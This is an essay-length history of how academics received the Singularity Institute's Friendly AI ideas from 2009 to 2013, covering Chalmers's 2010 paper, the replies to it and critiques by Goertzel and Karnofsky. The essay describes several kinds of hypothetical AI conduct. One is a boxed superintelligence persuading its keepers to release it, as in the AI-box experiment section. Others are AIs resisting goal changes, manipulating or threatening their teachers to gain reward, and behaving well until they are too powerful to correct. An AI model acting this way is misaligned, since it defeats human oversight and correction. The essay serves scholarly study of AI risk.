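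Russell and Norvig worry mainly that an AI's values might change as it learns. They imagine an AI that notices humans killing insects for having primitive brains, and concludes that it is allowed to kill humans for the same reason. They overlook a conflict between this worry and Omohundro's claim that a capable AI would resist changes to its basic goals. If Omohundro was right, the danger would be that the AI's designers had given it a bad goal and could no longer correct it.

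### Moral Machines

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines act morally. For instance, a robot that brings hospital patients their medicine needs a way to decide what to do when a patient refuses it. The best-known early book on the subject was *Moral Machines* (Oxford University Press, 2009) by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wallach and Allen sort the research into projects that write an ethical theory directly into a robot, projects that rely on machine learning or artificial evolution, and projects that combine the two.

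Wallach had spoken at the 2007 Summit, so he and Allen could easily have learned about the institute's work. They discussed the advocates of Friendly AI in their book, but apparently without much sympathy or precision. Bayesian Investor's blog review, *Moral Machines* (2009), called the book "complacent about the risks of superhuman AI" and its discussion of these advocates "a bit confused". Wallach and Allen had wondered whether the advocates were trying to calm fears about AI, but the reviewer had seen them consistently trying to make AI researchers more afraid. The institute's own publications support the reviewer's account.

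Wallach and Allen also mention an argument that any AI would value humans because their varied ideas would help it search for new ones. If correct, this could have made Friendly AI unnecessary. Bayesian Investor asked what would stop such an AI from tampering with human minds to make them more varied. This is a good objection, because the argument gives an AI a reason to keep a source of ideas but no reason to care what happens to the people who supply them.

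Allen took a similar line two years later in an essay for the New York Times. In an extract, *The Future of Moral Machines* (Allen 2011), he wrote that he was "skeptical about the Singularity", partly because its believers assumed that intelligence was fundamentally a computational process. He added that "friendly A.I." would need considerable scientific progress, and that the optimists among those believers expected superhuman machines to be "essentially friendly to human beings". Some may have expected this, but the institute thought nearly the opposite. Allen dismissed the idea with a brief reason and didn't discuss Yudkowsky's argument.

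Allen and Wallach answered their critics in a later chapter for *Robot Ethics*, an MIT Press collection. The LessWrong post *Allen & Wallach on Friendly AI* quotes their reply to the complaint that *Moral Machines* had not given Friendly AI "its due". This time they name both the institute and Yudkowsky, and correctly describe the institute as concerned with threats to humanity's existence. They say Yudkowsky's work on AI systems with stable goals would clearly be valuable if it succeeded, but ask whether it will and what other advances would have to come first. They encourage the two groups to work together.

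The later reply is friendlier and more accurate, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's central point about timing. Wallach and Allen treated stable goals as something to discuss once the technology was further along, when Yudkowsky thought it might be too late.

Readers argued about this more directly under the LessWrong post. One agreed with Wallach and Allen that nobody knew what an AGI would look like, and suggested first building one less intelligent than a human, so that researchers could study it before building a more powerful one. Another replied that many lessons from a weak system might not carry over to a strong one. This reader added that it was very hard to know how intelligent a program was without running it, and that a program that was too clever could mislead the people studying it. The first reader accepted that this could happen but thought it unlikely, because AI would probably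 not jump straight past the level of a dog and then a human.

*Moral Machines* therefore seems to have described Friendly AI and speculated about its supporters' motives without testing the case for it. Blake, Stahl and Fairweather did more in their 2008 conference paper against Friendly AI, which cited *Creating Friendly AI* itself. In a version of that paper, *Robot Ethics*, they argue that if we want a robot to respect and protect people, we should make it a social being and treat it as an equal. They say that designers should try to give machines a nature like ours, and that an ethics like ours would follow.

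Blake and his co-authors admitted that this would guarantee nothing. It would also be very hard if Yudkowsky was right about the complex machinery behind human emotions. Even a successful copy might not be safe, given how people with great power have often behaved. But they did offer an alternative, and they used one of the institute's web documents, which Yudkowsky had already disowned.

### The AAAI panel

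While Russell and Norvig were preparing their new edition, a group of prominent AI researchers met to discuss many of the same questions. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, chaired by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including Margaret Boden, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. Nineteen of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975.

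Nobody from the institute's staff was on the panel, and neither Russell nor Norvig was a member. Thrun had spoken at the first Singularity Summit, and MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists him among its past speakers.

In an interim account that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", about a coming singularity, and about humans losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The group that had looked at these questions wanted to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were. But the panellists agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". That request was reasonable, since Good's description was only a few sentences long and did not specify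 how fast the process would go.

Horvitz and Selman did not name the institute or Yudkowsky, and their report has no reference list. They used Kurzweil to represent the hopeful view of the future, and popular novels and films to represent the fearful one. This left out the institute's position that a superintelligence could be either very good or very bad for humanity, depending on how people designed it. The panel's web page mentions Good and Vinge. Horvitz and Selman say that panellists "reviewed prior writings" about an intelligence explosion but don't say which, so some panellists may well have read Yudkowsky too.

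The interim report also gives very little reason for the panel's scepticism. It refers to "the overall comfort of scientists" without explaining it, though it does say that AI had progressed gracefully and that researchers found the pace somewhat disappointing. Yudkowsky had already argued in his chapter that slow progress by human researchers does not show that an AI would be slow to improve itself. His argument may have been wrong, but the report doesn't answer it. The report is best read as a dismissal of the intelligence explosion in general, and we can't learn from it what the panellists thought of the institute's version.

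In 2012, when Horvitz and Selman reprinted the report in the collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, the abstract still said that the final version had not appeared. The book also included chapters by members of the institute's staff and a short comment on the report by the AI researcher Itamar Arel, who had spoken at the 2009 Summit. Arel thought the report reflected researchers' disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough, and warned that dismissing the possibility of human-level AI might one day look like "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

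## David Chalmers's 2010 paper and the replies to it

In 2009 the institute invited David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, to speak at its Singularity Summit in New York. The invitation led him to write *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), a 59-page article in the Journal of Consciousness Studies. He also presented the material at eight other places, including West Point and Delhi, and thanked six people for comments on the text. Two of the six worked at the institute, Carl Shulman as a researcher and Michael Vassar as its president.

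Chalmers's citations therefore count as insider ones, but he had found some of the material long before the invitation. In the article he says he first heard of the "singularity" in 1997. *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) adds that he found the term on Yudkowsky's website, which also introduced him to the idea that growth in machine intelligence and growth in computing speed might combine. He had been thinking about an intelligence explosion since the early 1990s, when he was a graduate student. He felt at the time that he had thought of it himself, though he later suspected the influence of others, including Moravec. Chalmers, who became a leader in the philosophy of mind, had thus read Yudkowsky's web pages three years before the institute existed and twelve years before it invited him. This is better evidence that the writing could attract strangers than the citations in the article are.

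### The argument in premises

Chalmers wanted to set out Good's argument so precisely that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

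1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of the argument has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument's timeline is much more cautious than that of most writing on the subject at the time.

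Chalmers gives two arguments that there will be AI. The first is that the brain is a machine and people will eventually be able to emulate it, meaning simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so deliberate designers should be able to do it faster. His case for the step to AI+ relies on the fact that people can usually improve a method that works. Ordinary reproduction is an exception, because it creates human-level intelligence but people can't create greater intelligence by getting better at it. Computer programs and learning algorithms are better candidates, because almost every program so far has had room for improvement.

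The step to AI++ needs the most support. It depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that a given increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can build a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the machine after 49 generations will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. But if the gains shrink by half each time, to 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, the process can continue forever without producing a machine more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the first.

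Chalmers thinks such diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind. He answers that small differences in design ability often have large effects, and gives the example of Alan Turing, who designed a computer, whereas an average person designs nothing important. This reply is weak because one extreme case is little evidence about the general relation between intelligence and design. He also says that a machine only slightly more intelligent than us, but much faster, could have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion. He expects the most likely defeaters to be motivational, with people or machines choosing not to build the next system.

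Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in 2008, with the chain-reaction comparison in his Oxford chapter and in his exchange with Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Chalmers cites the chapter for a different point and does not cite the exchange. He fairly credits the reasoning to Good, and nothing indicates that he took his version from the blog.

### What Chalmers took from Yudkowsky

Chalmers cites five works by Yudkowsky: an essay from 1996, a 2007 page on the meanings of "singularity", the 2002 page on the AI-box experiment, the Oxford chapter and *Creating Friendly AI*. He cites them only in the first 34 pages. The rest of the article is mostly about whether a person could survive being copied into a computer.

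| Work | Form | Where Chalmers cites it | In his reference list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 essay | Web page | Main text (twice) and a footnote | Yes |
| *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) | Book-length web document | Two footnotes | No |
| AI-box experiment (2002) | Web page | Footnote | Yes |
| Singularity schools (2007) | Web page | Footnote | Yes |
| Oxford chapter (2008) | Book chapter | Main text | Yes |

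Chalmers quotes the 1996 essay on what he calls the speed explosion. In this argument, human designers double the speed of computers every two years until machines take over the designing. Two years later the machines run twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time never exceeds four years, so on paper speed becomes infinite within four years. Chalmers points out that physical limits would prevent this, but he thinks the process could still go far beyond human capacity. He credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985, and credits Yudkowsky only with "a succinct version".

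Chalmers uses the source carefully but gets its title wrong, calling Yudkowsky's essay "Staring at the Singularity" instead of "Staring into the Singularity". The essay predates the institute by four years, so strictly it belongs to Yudkowsky's reception and not to the institute's.

Chalmers returns to the essay to reject its forecast of a singularity by 2021. Yudkowsky had extrapolated from hardware trends, but Chalmers thinks the main difficulty is finding the right algorithms. He would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he puts the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat more than half. In a footnote he adds that Yudkowsky had since marked the essay "obsolete" and no longer endorsed the estimate or the reasoning from hardware. Few scholars who used these early web documents mentioned that their author had changed his mind.

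Chalmers briefly cites the 2007 page, in which Yudkowsky separated three schools of thought that all used the word "singularity". One, associated with Kurzweil, expects technological change to keep accelerating. Another, associated with Vinge, holds that nobody can predict what happens after machines become more intelligent than people. The third is Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers calls the taxonomy useful and says he will use the word only for the intelligence explosion.

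### The AI-box experiment

Chalmers cites the AI-box page when he considers keeping an AI inside a simulated world until people can be sure it is safe. Yudkowsky, playing the AI, had persuaded the gatekeeper to release it in both 2002 sessions. He wrote on Overcoming Bias in 2008 that he had since played three more, for larger sums, and had lost two.

Chalmers calls the perfect version of this plan the "leakproof singularity", and argues that it is either impossible or pointless. An AI that has no effect on us is useless to us, but once we observe it, information leaks out and the AI can influence us through what we see. If it can talk to us, it might offer to cure diseases or end poverty in return for access to our world. A superintelligence could work out which messages would make its keepers give in. It might not even need a conversation, because it could learn a good deal about human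 psychology from human texts. The people running the simulation would therefore have to keep information about themselves out of it, which is hard when they designed the AI's world.

Chalmers still thinks that developers should start with simulated worlds, since confinement might hold for early systems and is almost certainly safer than giving them bodies. His argument doesn't rely on the experiment, which he describes in one sentence without mentioning who won, whereas Bostrom had treated the result as evidence in 2003. Chalmers's caution was wise, because although three wins in five private games suggest that a gatekeeper's determination is not enough, games between two people cannot show what a superintelligence could do.

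### Provably friendly AI

Chalmers cites the Oxford chapter in his section on giving machines the right values. He says that some proponents, with Yudkowsky as his example, want "provably friendly AI", whose designers could prove that it will always have certain benign values and that every system it creates will have them too. He thinks it would be optimistic to expect the first AI to be built this way, because a project under such strict requirements would presumably be slower than its rivals. But he calls it an ideal to aim for, and suggests making as sure as possible that the first AI+ systems share our values and then leaving it to them to pass those values on.

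This discussion is short, but it counts as engagement because Chalmers states the proposal and judges it. His alternative does not solve a problem that the proof was meant to solve. If the first systems' values are slightly wrong, their successors may inherit the mistake, and Chalmers writes that we should expect disaster from a powerful AI with the wrong values.

In the same section, Chalmers discusses Hume's view that a being of any level of intelligence can have any values, which Bostrom later called the orthogonality thesis. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view. He describes it as common in discussions of AI and doesn't name anyone at the institute as a source for it.

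Chalmers also answers a 2009 post by Hanson on Overcoming Bias, which argued that it matters more for AIs to obey the law than to share our values. Chalmers replies that a much more powerful AI would have little reason to obey our laws, and that its own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants. He includes the post in his reference list, at a time when even the institute's own bibliography of AI risk left such posts out.

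### The missing reference

Chalmers cites *Creating Friendly AI* in two footnotes but, strangely, omits it from his reference list. He recommends this "book-length web document" in footnote 17, at the beginning of his main discussion of values, and says it covers most of the section's issues in much more depth. In footnote 25 he mentions it again, for its more specific advice on design.

The omission was probably an accident. Chalmers lists three of Yudkowsky's web pages and two blog posts by other people, so he had no objection to web sources. But he cites most works by author and year, and in both footnotes he gives only the title of *Creating Friendly AI* and the name of the institute. He does much the same with one of his own papers, "Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia", which is also missing from the list. Whoever compiled the references may have searched the text for names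 and dates.

A full reference would not have been difficult to write. The *AI risk bibliography (draft)* lists Yudkowsky as the author, June 15, 2001 as the date, and the institute as the publisher. Without a full reference, an index built only from reference lists will show four citations of Yudkowsky in the article, one to a chapter published by Oxford University Press and three to pages on his personal site, but none to anything the institute published. A full-text search for his name would also miss the two footnotes, because neither mentions him.

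Footnote 17 is generous but not very informative. For instance, Chalmers warns that an AI built to make sure our values are fulfilled might do so by changing our values. He also warns that people could not expect to survive in the long run alongside an AI that valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence. Both warnings are close to arguments Yudkowsky had made, but Chalmers gives no source for either, so a reader can't tell whether he found them in *Creating Friendly AI*, found them in another work he recommends, or thought of them himself.

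Footnote 25, which has a little more substance, observes that the advice in *Creating Friendly AI* requires "a specific sort of goal-based architecture", and that the first AI may not have one. This is a good objection, because Chalmers thought AI was more likely to come from learning or artificial evolution than from direct programming, and a designer who trains a system cannot simply write its goals down. He apparently didn't know that Yudkowsky had given up the document's ideas by 2006. The document carried no warning as plain as the one on the 1996 essay.

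In footnote 7, Chalmers also acknowledges that others had discussed his main themes "many times before", especially outside academia. He wanted to examine some of those themes philosophically, perhaps strengthen their foundations, and bring them to the attention of philosophers and scientists. The main text places the non-academic discussion in internet forums, popular media and books, and workshops run by "the independent Singularity Institute". He calls academic resistance to the subject a shame and suggests that the subject's speculative flavour may be the cause.

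Chalmers did not present the institute's ideas as his own. But a philosopher who wanted to cite someone on the intelligence explosion could now cite him, and had little reason to look up the online sources in his footnotes.

### The symposium of 2012

The article ended with a call for responses. Chalmers had agreed on the plan with the guest editor, Uziel Awret, after a consciousness conference in Tucson in 2010, and the journal received enough replies to fill two special issues. In his introduction to the first, Awret (2012) credits Chalmers with the first detailed and comprehensive philosophical analysis of the singularity. He traces the idea's earlier history through Good, Vinge and several science fiction writers. He never names Yudkowsky, and he mentions the institute only in a paragraph quoted from Chalmers.

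There were 26 contributions in all. Chalmers counts about four that endorse a singularity wholeheartedly, eleven that are sympathetic, three that are mildly sceptical and seven that are thoroughly so. (That makes 25. He leaves out Richard Brown's paper, which is about consciousness.) At least seven of the 26 have an author with a tie to the institute:

- Shulman worked there, and wrote his reply with Bostrom.
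- Goertzel, Hanson, Kurzweil, Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had all spoken at its Summits.
- Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, was the co-author, with one of the institute's research associates, of *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, which has the institute's name on its title page.

Three of these seven replies are among the four that Chalmers calls wholehearted endorsements, three are among the sympathetic ones, and Hanson's is mildly sceptical. None of the seven thorough sceptics had any obvious tie to the institute. The symposium brought the subject to people well outside the institute's circle, but it did not persuade many of them.

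### Replies that drew on the institute's work

Hutter, an AI researcher who had also commented on Chalmers's draft, cites Yudkowsky's Oxford chapter in passing near the end of *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), where he wonders which values everyone would want to survive into the future and suggests diversity "or friendly AI". He then says the question is beyond the scope of his article. The citation is slightly odd because Friendly AI is a plan for building machines, not a value like diversity.

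Hutter's reference list also includes the 1996 essay, under the same wrong title that Chalmers gave it. He probably copied the entry from Chalmers's list, though he may have read the essay as well. Bibliographers treat a repeated mistake like this as a sign that someone copied the citation without checking the original.

In his own argument, which has little to do with the institute, Hutter asks whether "intelligence explosion" means anything definite, and uses chess as an example. Suppose perfect play scores 1 and a program improves from 0.9 to 0.99, a very small gain on that scale. If we instead measure intelligence as 1 divided by the distance from perfection, the same improvement takes the program from 10 to 100, and its score will rise without limit as it approaches perfect play. Chalmers had conceded that his argument works only on some scales, but Hutter's example makes the difficulty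 much easier to see.

Hutter also thinks that AIXI, his mathematical model of a perfect reward-seeking agent, would probably not drug itself, because it would die and lose its future rewards, but would probably manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward. Yudkowsky and Hibbard had argued over similar questions by email in 2003. Hutter cites his own work and that of other AI researchers instead of their exchange. Anyone who studies reward-seeking agents will come to these questions sooner or later, so the overlap is not good evidence of uncredited use.

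Yampolskiy's reply discussed the leakproof singularity, the part of Chalmers's article that cites the AI-box page. According to Chalmers, Yampolskiy traced the problem to Butler Lampson's 1973 computer security paper on how to stop a program from leaking information. This gave confinement a respectable history in computer science, independent of the institute. Yampolskiy concluded that nobody should release a confined AI, even one that seemed benign. Chalmers disagreed because someone would eventually build an unconfined AI, and he thought it better for the first one to be benign.

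Goertzel had once praised Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* as "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". In his reply to Chalmers, he proposes an "AI Nanny", a slightly superhuman system with surveillance powers that would hold back more advanced AI until people understood the risks. Chalmers objects that a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. By the time it was ready, someone would probably have built a more intelligent ordinary AI that the nanny could not control.

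Hanson's reply continues the argument he had begun on his blog. He compares the conflict between people and machines to the ordinary conflict between old and young, and thinks contracts and law could manage both. Chalmers answers, much as he had in 2010, that the difference in power is too great. He says people might have little to offer such machines in payment, and points to what has happened when invaders met indigenous societies. According to *Hutter on Singularity*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson had posted his reply there the previous July, months before the journal printed it. He also judged Hutter's reply the best of the thirteen in the first issue, apart from his own.

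The contribution from the institute's staff had the clearest effect on Chalmers. Awret had announced Shulman and Bostrom's article for the first issue, but it is not in the contents list from the publisher, Imprint Academic. The article examines Chalmers's argument that because evolution produced intelligence, people should be able to produce it too. But any being who can consider this argument must live somewhere that intelligence evolved. Whether that happens on one suitable planet in a thousand or one in a billion, every intelligent creature will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, so it cannot tell from this alone which figure is right.

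In their journal article, Shulman, a researcher at the institute, and Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, try to rescue the argument in two ways. They point to intelligence that evolved separately on Earth, as in octopuses, which suggests that evolving intelligence is not extraordinarily difficult. They also consider the assumption that we should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, which would favour intelligence evolving on one planet in a thousand over one in a billion. Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to both points, but the article helped to change his mind about his own argument. He decided that doubts about observers, together with doubts about the complexity of evolution, were enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role and to rely mainly on brain emulation.

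### The sceptics

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher who had commented on Chalmers's draft, objected to the step to AI++, arguing that if each improvement is much smaller than the last, the series will reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, because they require every new machine to improve on its creator by at least a fixed amount. This reply is correct but not very satisfying, because it moves McDermott's doubt from the logic of the argument to the premise that machines can keep making improvements of that size. Chalmers admits that he has no knockdown argument for that premise.

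Chalmers was disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis. That seems a little unfair to McDermott and to Igor Aleksander, another AI researcher, who according to Awret suggested that increases in intelligence might bring diminishing returns in design ability. The best test of the thesis came from outside the symposium, when a teacher asked after a talk at Berkeley why the same reasoning did not predict a "teaching explosion", in which excellent teachers train still better teachers without end. Chalmers answered that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and that human brains impose their own limits. He thought machine design might differ in these respects, which is plausible, but he did not show that it does.

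The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued that if a singularity is likely, simulated people will far outnumber real ones, so we are probably simulated. Our creators would then be likely to destroy us before we became a threat to them. Chalmers replied that most simulations would probably run with nobody watching, like a program that a scientist leaves on overnight. Prinz's argument starts from Bostrom's work on simulations, not from anything the institute published.

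Some contributors objected to the discussion itself. McDermott thought that environmental catastrophe and nuclear war deserved more attention, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett said the same of our dependence on the internet. Schmidhuber was one of the most enthusiastic believers in a singularity, but he wanted people to discuss it less abstractly because he thought his own designs for self-improving programs were already well advanced. All three were criticizing a kind of work rather than the institute in particular. Chalmers replied to the first two that even a 1 percent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it, leaving thousands to work on the internet and millions on the environment. He replied to Schmidhuber that the programs had advanced much further in theory than in practice.

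In *The Mystery of David Chalmers*, Dennett (2012) hardly discussed the singularity. He read the 2010 paper as a mystery story whose real subject was Chalmers's theory of consciousness. His one concrete objection to the paper's main argument was that any measure of intelligence people devised would be too centred on humans. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about.

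Awret and Chalmers each survey the 26 contributions. Apart from discussing Shulman's own article, neither traces any contributor's argument to Yudkowsky or to an institute document. The contributors may have cited such documents more often than the surveys suggest. A reliable count would need to cover footnotes as well as reference lists, as Chalmers's own article shows.

A citation index could also easily miss the mentions of Yudkowsky and the institute in Chalmers's reply, because its bibliography has no entry for either. The reply names Yudkowsky once, for the website Chalmers read in 1997, and the institute once, as Shulman's employer. Chalmers does apologise for not citing Dennett's 1978 essay "Where Am I?", which had influenced him significantly, when he wrote about copying a mind into a computer in 2010. He explains that such classics are easy to take as "part of the common background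 context". His admission makes this a clear case of uncredited use, and he left the essay out because it was so familiar, not to hide its influence.

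## Complaints about the institute's scholarship, and its response, 2010 to 2013

Most of the replies to Chalmers discussed Good's argument rather than the institute's own writing, but three other critics addressed that writing directly. Ben Goertzel, whose AI project the institute had once helped fund, criticised its views in a blog post in October 2010. Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed the institute for donors in May 2012. That year Colin Allen, who co-wrote *Moral Machines*, commented on a chapter by Yudkowsky in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection from the academic publisher Springer.

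Critics thought the institute's arguments were mistaken or unsupported. They also complained that it had not set out its case clearly, kept up with recent research or persuaded experts. Clearer papers and longer reference lists could answer these complaints about how it published, but could not fix a bad argument.

### Complaints about the arguments

The editors of *Singularity Hypotheses* wanted to turn the idea of a singularity into "a coherent and falsifiable conjecture", and they printed critical commentaries after the chapters. Yudkowsky's chapter, "Friendly Artificial Intelligence", abridges his 2008 Oxford chapter. In his commentary, Allen accepted its warnings about philosophical and technical failure but compared them to the stockbroker's advice to "buy low, sell high", which is correct but doesn't help anyone choose a stock. He had first heard the chapter's story about the army's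 tanks more than 25 years earlier and thought it taught very little. He also called it "facile" to say that programmers need to know only Bayesian probability theory to build an AI that discovers the orbits of the planets, and he asked whether Bayesian methods, if they can do that, can also discover "nice" AI.

Allen called Yudkowsky's account of engineering "shallow". In that account, engineers use a rigorous theory to pick a design and then build it. Allen replied that engineers modify inherited designs, testing and refining them repeatedly. He argued that anyone who wants a friendly AI therefore needs to know which existing technology it will come from. A machine that reasons from explicit rules may fail differently from one that has learned its behaviour, and an AI descended from self-driving cars may bring different risks from one descended from military robots.

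This is a good objection to the chapter as practical advice, since Yudkowsky offered no design. But it does not address his reason for distrusting tests, that an AI might behave well while weak and go wrong only once it was too powerful to correct. Allen fairly complained that Yudkowsky asks readers to "flash forward" to a superhuman machine without explaining how it came about, but Allen did not explain how tests on a weaker machine would reveal the problem. His question about Bayesian methods is easier to answer. An AI can work out the planets' orbits by observation, but observation alone will not tell it which outcomes it ought to aim for.

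Goertzel's target was broader. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, rejected the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably bring the human race to an end. He wrote the essay, which the think tank IEET reposted, after people influenced by the institute filled the comments on his blog with hopes that his project would fail. He could not find the argument for the claim set out anywhere, so he put one together himself:

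1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon come to have little respect for them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably friendly design will probably produce an AI that does not respect people's right to exist.

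Goertzel agreed that the conclusion made sense if one accepted the premises, but he found only the first reasonably plausible. He thought human values were robust, because they had changed many times and already took many forms. He expected a gradual path to the point where a hard takeoff became possible, and had no strong view of how such a takeoff would turn out. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe, because a proof would rely on current physics, which scientists might revise, and on a precise definition of safety, which nobody had. He wanted to build early AGIs such as "artificial toddlers", study their ethics along with their intelligence, and then decide whether to go further.

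Goertzel's point about values is weaker than it looks. Human values have changed a great deal, but only among people who, as Yudkowsky had argued in 2008, all had much the same emotional makeup. An AI need not share that makeup, so the history of human values tells us little about how an AI's values would change. Goertzel's point about the takeoff was stronger, because Yudkowsky had supported the takeoff with analogies and had not estimated its probability.

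Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) made three objections to the institute's case. The first was that a supposedly friendly AI would itself be extremely dangerous. Even if the institute built one and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked the argument for its safety, Karnofsky put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 percent. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where a proof that a system is secure may be wrong or may rest on the wrong definition of security.

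Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent, a distinction for which Bostrom later cited him in *Superintelligence*. Both kinds of program calculate which action would best achieve some aim. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool displays the result and leaves the decision to a person. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, and it has no reason to trick the driver. Karnofsky thought that an AGI could work this way, and that people could use it to help solve the problem of friendliness. He complained that the institute's papers assumed an agent. A paper by Omohundro that people often recommended to him included having goals in its definition of AI.

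Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute's scenario depended on too many specific assumptions. He thought there was a more than 90 percent chance that its distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. He compared some of its work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, replied two months later in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser, 2012). He agreed that building a friendly AI would be very hard, and added some difficulties that Karnofsky had left out, but he thought that not trying would almost certainly be worse. He also summarised a separate reply on tools by Yudkowsky, who argued that a question-answering AI would still need a model of the world and of its user, and would have hidden dangers. Muehlhauser added that agents are more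 powerful than tools, so there would be incentives to build them, and that even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh might build an agent.

Karnofsky had already considered people who build an agent to gain power, and thought they would be too reckless to use a theory of friendliness even if they had one. A system administrator answered this indirectly in the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, describing how they wrote programs that answered a question and, once the programs did so reliably, let them act with as little human input as possible. Someone like this, who wants to save effort and is neither reckless nor seeking power, might well use a theory of friendliness. In the same comments, Yudkowsky wrote that "correctly shaping math for a 'tool' isn't much easier", although he did not deny that a tool might be somewhat safer.

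Muehlhauser replied to the third objection that the case for studying AI risk did not depend on a hard takeoff. He argued that machines would eventually do most work, that they would not necessarily do what people wanted, and that starting research now could improve the odds of a good outcome. This version is easier to defend than the one Karnofsky had attacked. But Muehlhauser said he had condensed it from the outline of a paper that he and three others had lacked the resources to write. The institute had not yet published the argument, so Karnofsky could hardly have been expected to answer it.

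### Complaints about how the institute published

Goertzel and Karnofsky had both read a great deal of the institute's writing, and both found its case unclear. Goertzel had "at least skimmed" everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, and he invited readers to send him a link if he had missed a clear statement. Three days after the date of his essay, someone posted a page on LessWrong titled "What I would like the SIAI to publish". Karnofsky thought the institute's arguments were "too vague" to refute decisively, because he could not tell which of several possible answers to his objections the institute would defend.

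Goertzel overstated the problem. Yudkowsky's Oxford chapter does give reasons for thinking that minds could vary enormously and that an AI might improve itself quickly. But it does not defend the claim Goertzel cared about most, that disaster is likely.

Muehlhauser hardly disputed the complaint. After reading Karnofsky's draft, he told him that his objections were either correct or ones the institute had not answered in clear writing. In his July reply he quoted the writer Chris Hallquist, who had tried to reconstruct Yudkowsky's side of the debate with Hanson, filled the gaps with his best guesses, and "still ended up with very little". Muehlhauser also tried a direct written exchange with Goertzel, which began in January 2012, more than a year after the essay. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) opens with a list of points on which the two seemed to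 agree, including that humanity was on a risky course.

Both critics also thought the institute had too little support from people whose opinions mattered. Goertzel wrote that Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil all knew the institute's views well and did not accept the "Scary Idea". He gave no references, and Bostrom was a doubtful example because Bostrom had written in 2003 that a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness. Karnofsky had heard people mention Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel as impressive supporters. He could find no public statement by either man endorsing the institute's specific claims, and their talks led him to think they probably disagreed with those claims.

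Muehlhauser conceded the institute had few impressive endorsements and said it had not tried very hard to get them. When he became director and phoned its advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. His best evidence of expert interest was Russell and Norvig's textbook, which discussed Yudkowsky and Omohundro and, he said, ignored the much larger field of machine ethics. The textbook shows that two leading AI researchers thought the subject belonged in a general course, but it is weaker as an endorsement because they followed their summary of Yudkowsky with a proposal for checks and balances that was not his.

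In an earlier post on GiveWell's blog, Karnofsky had called it a shame that many people "laugh off" discussion of AI's risks. But he took experts' silence as a sign that they had good reasons not to worry. He later wrote on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell, that he had thought the difference between tools and agents might be one of those reasons. He changed his mind as he came to know AI researchers better and saw how people received *Superintelligence*. The lack of endorsements in 2012 was therefore weaker evidence against the institute's arguments than he had believed.

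The complaint about the institute's track record was harder to answer. Karnofsky thought the institute published little for the number of people it employed, and that its staff spent most of their time on LessWrong posts, rationality training and other things only loosely connected to AI. The institute itself counted five peer-reviewed publications between 2000 and 2011, which supports him. Goertzel claimed that one of his own designs came closer to a provably friendly AI than anything the institute had made public, though he admitted that the design used too much computing power to be built.

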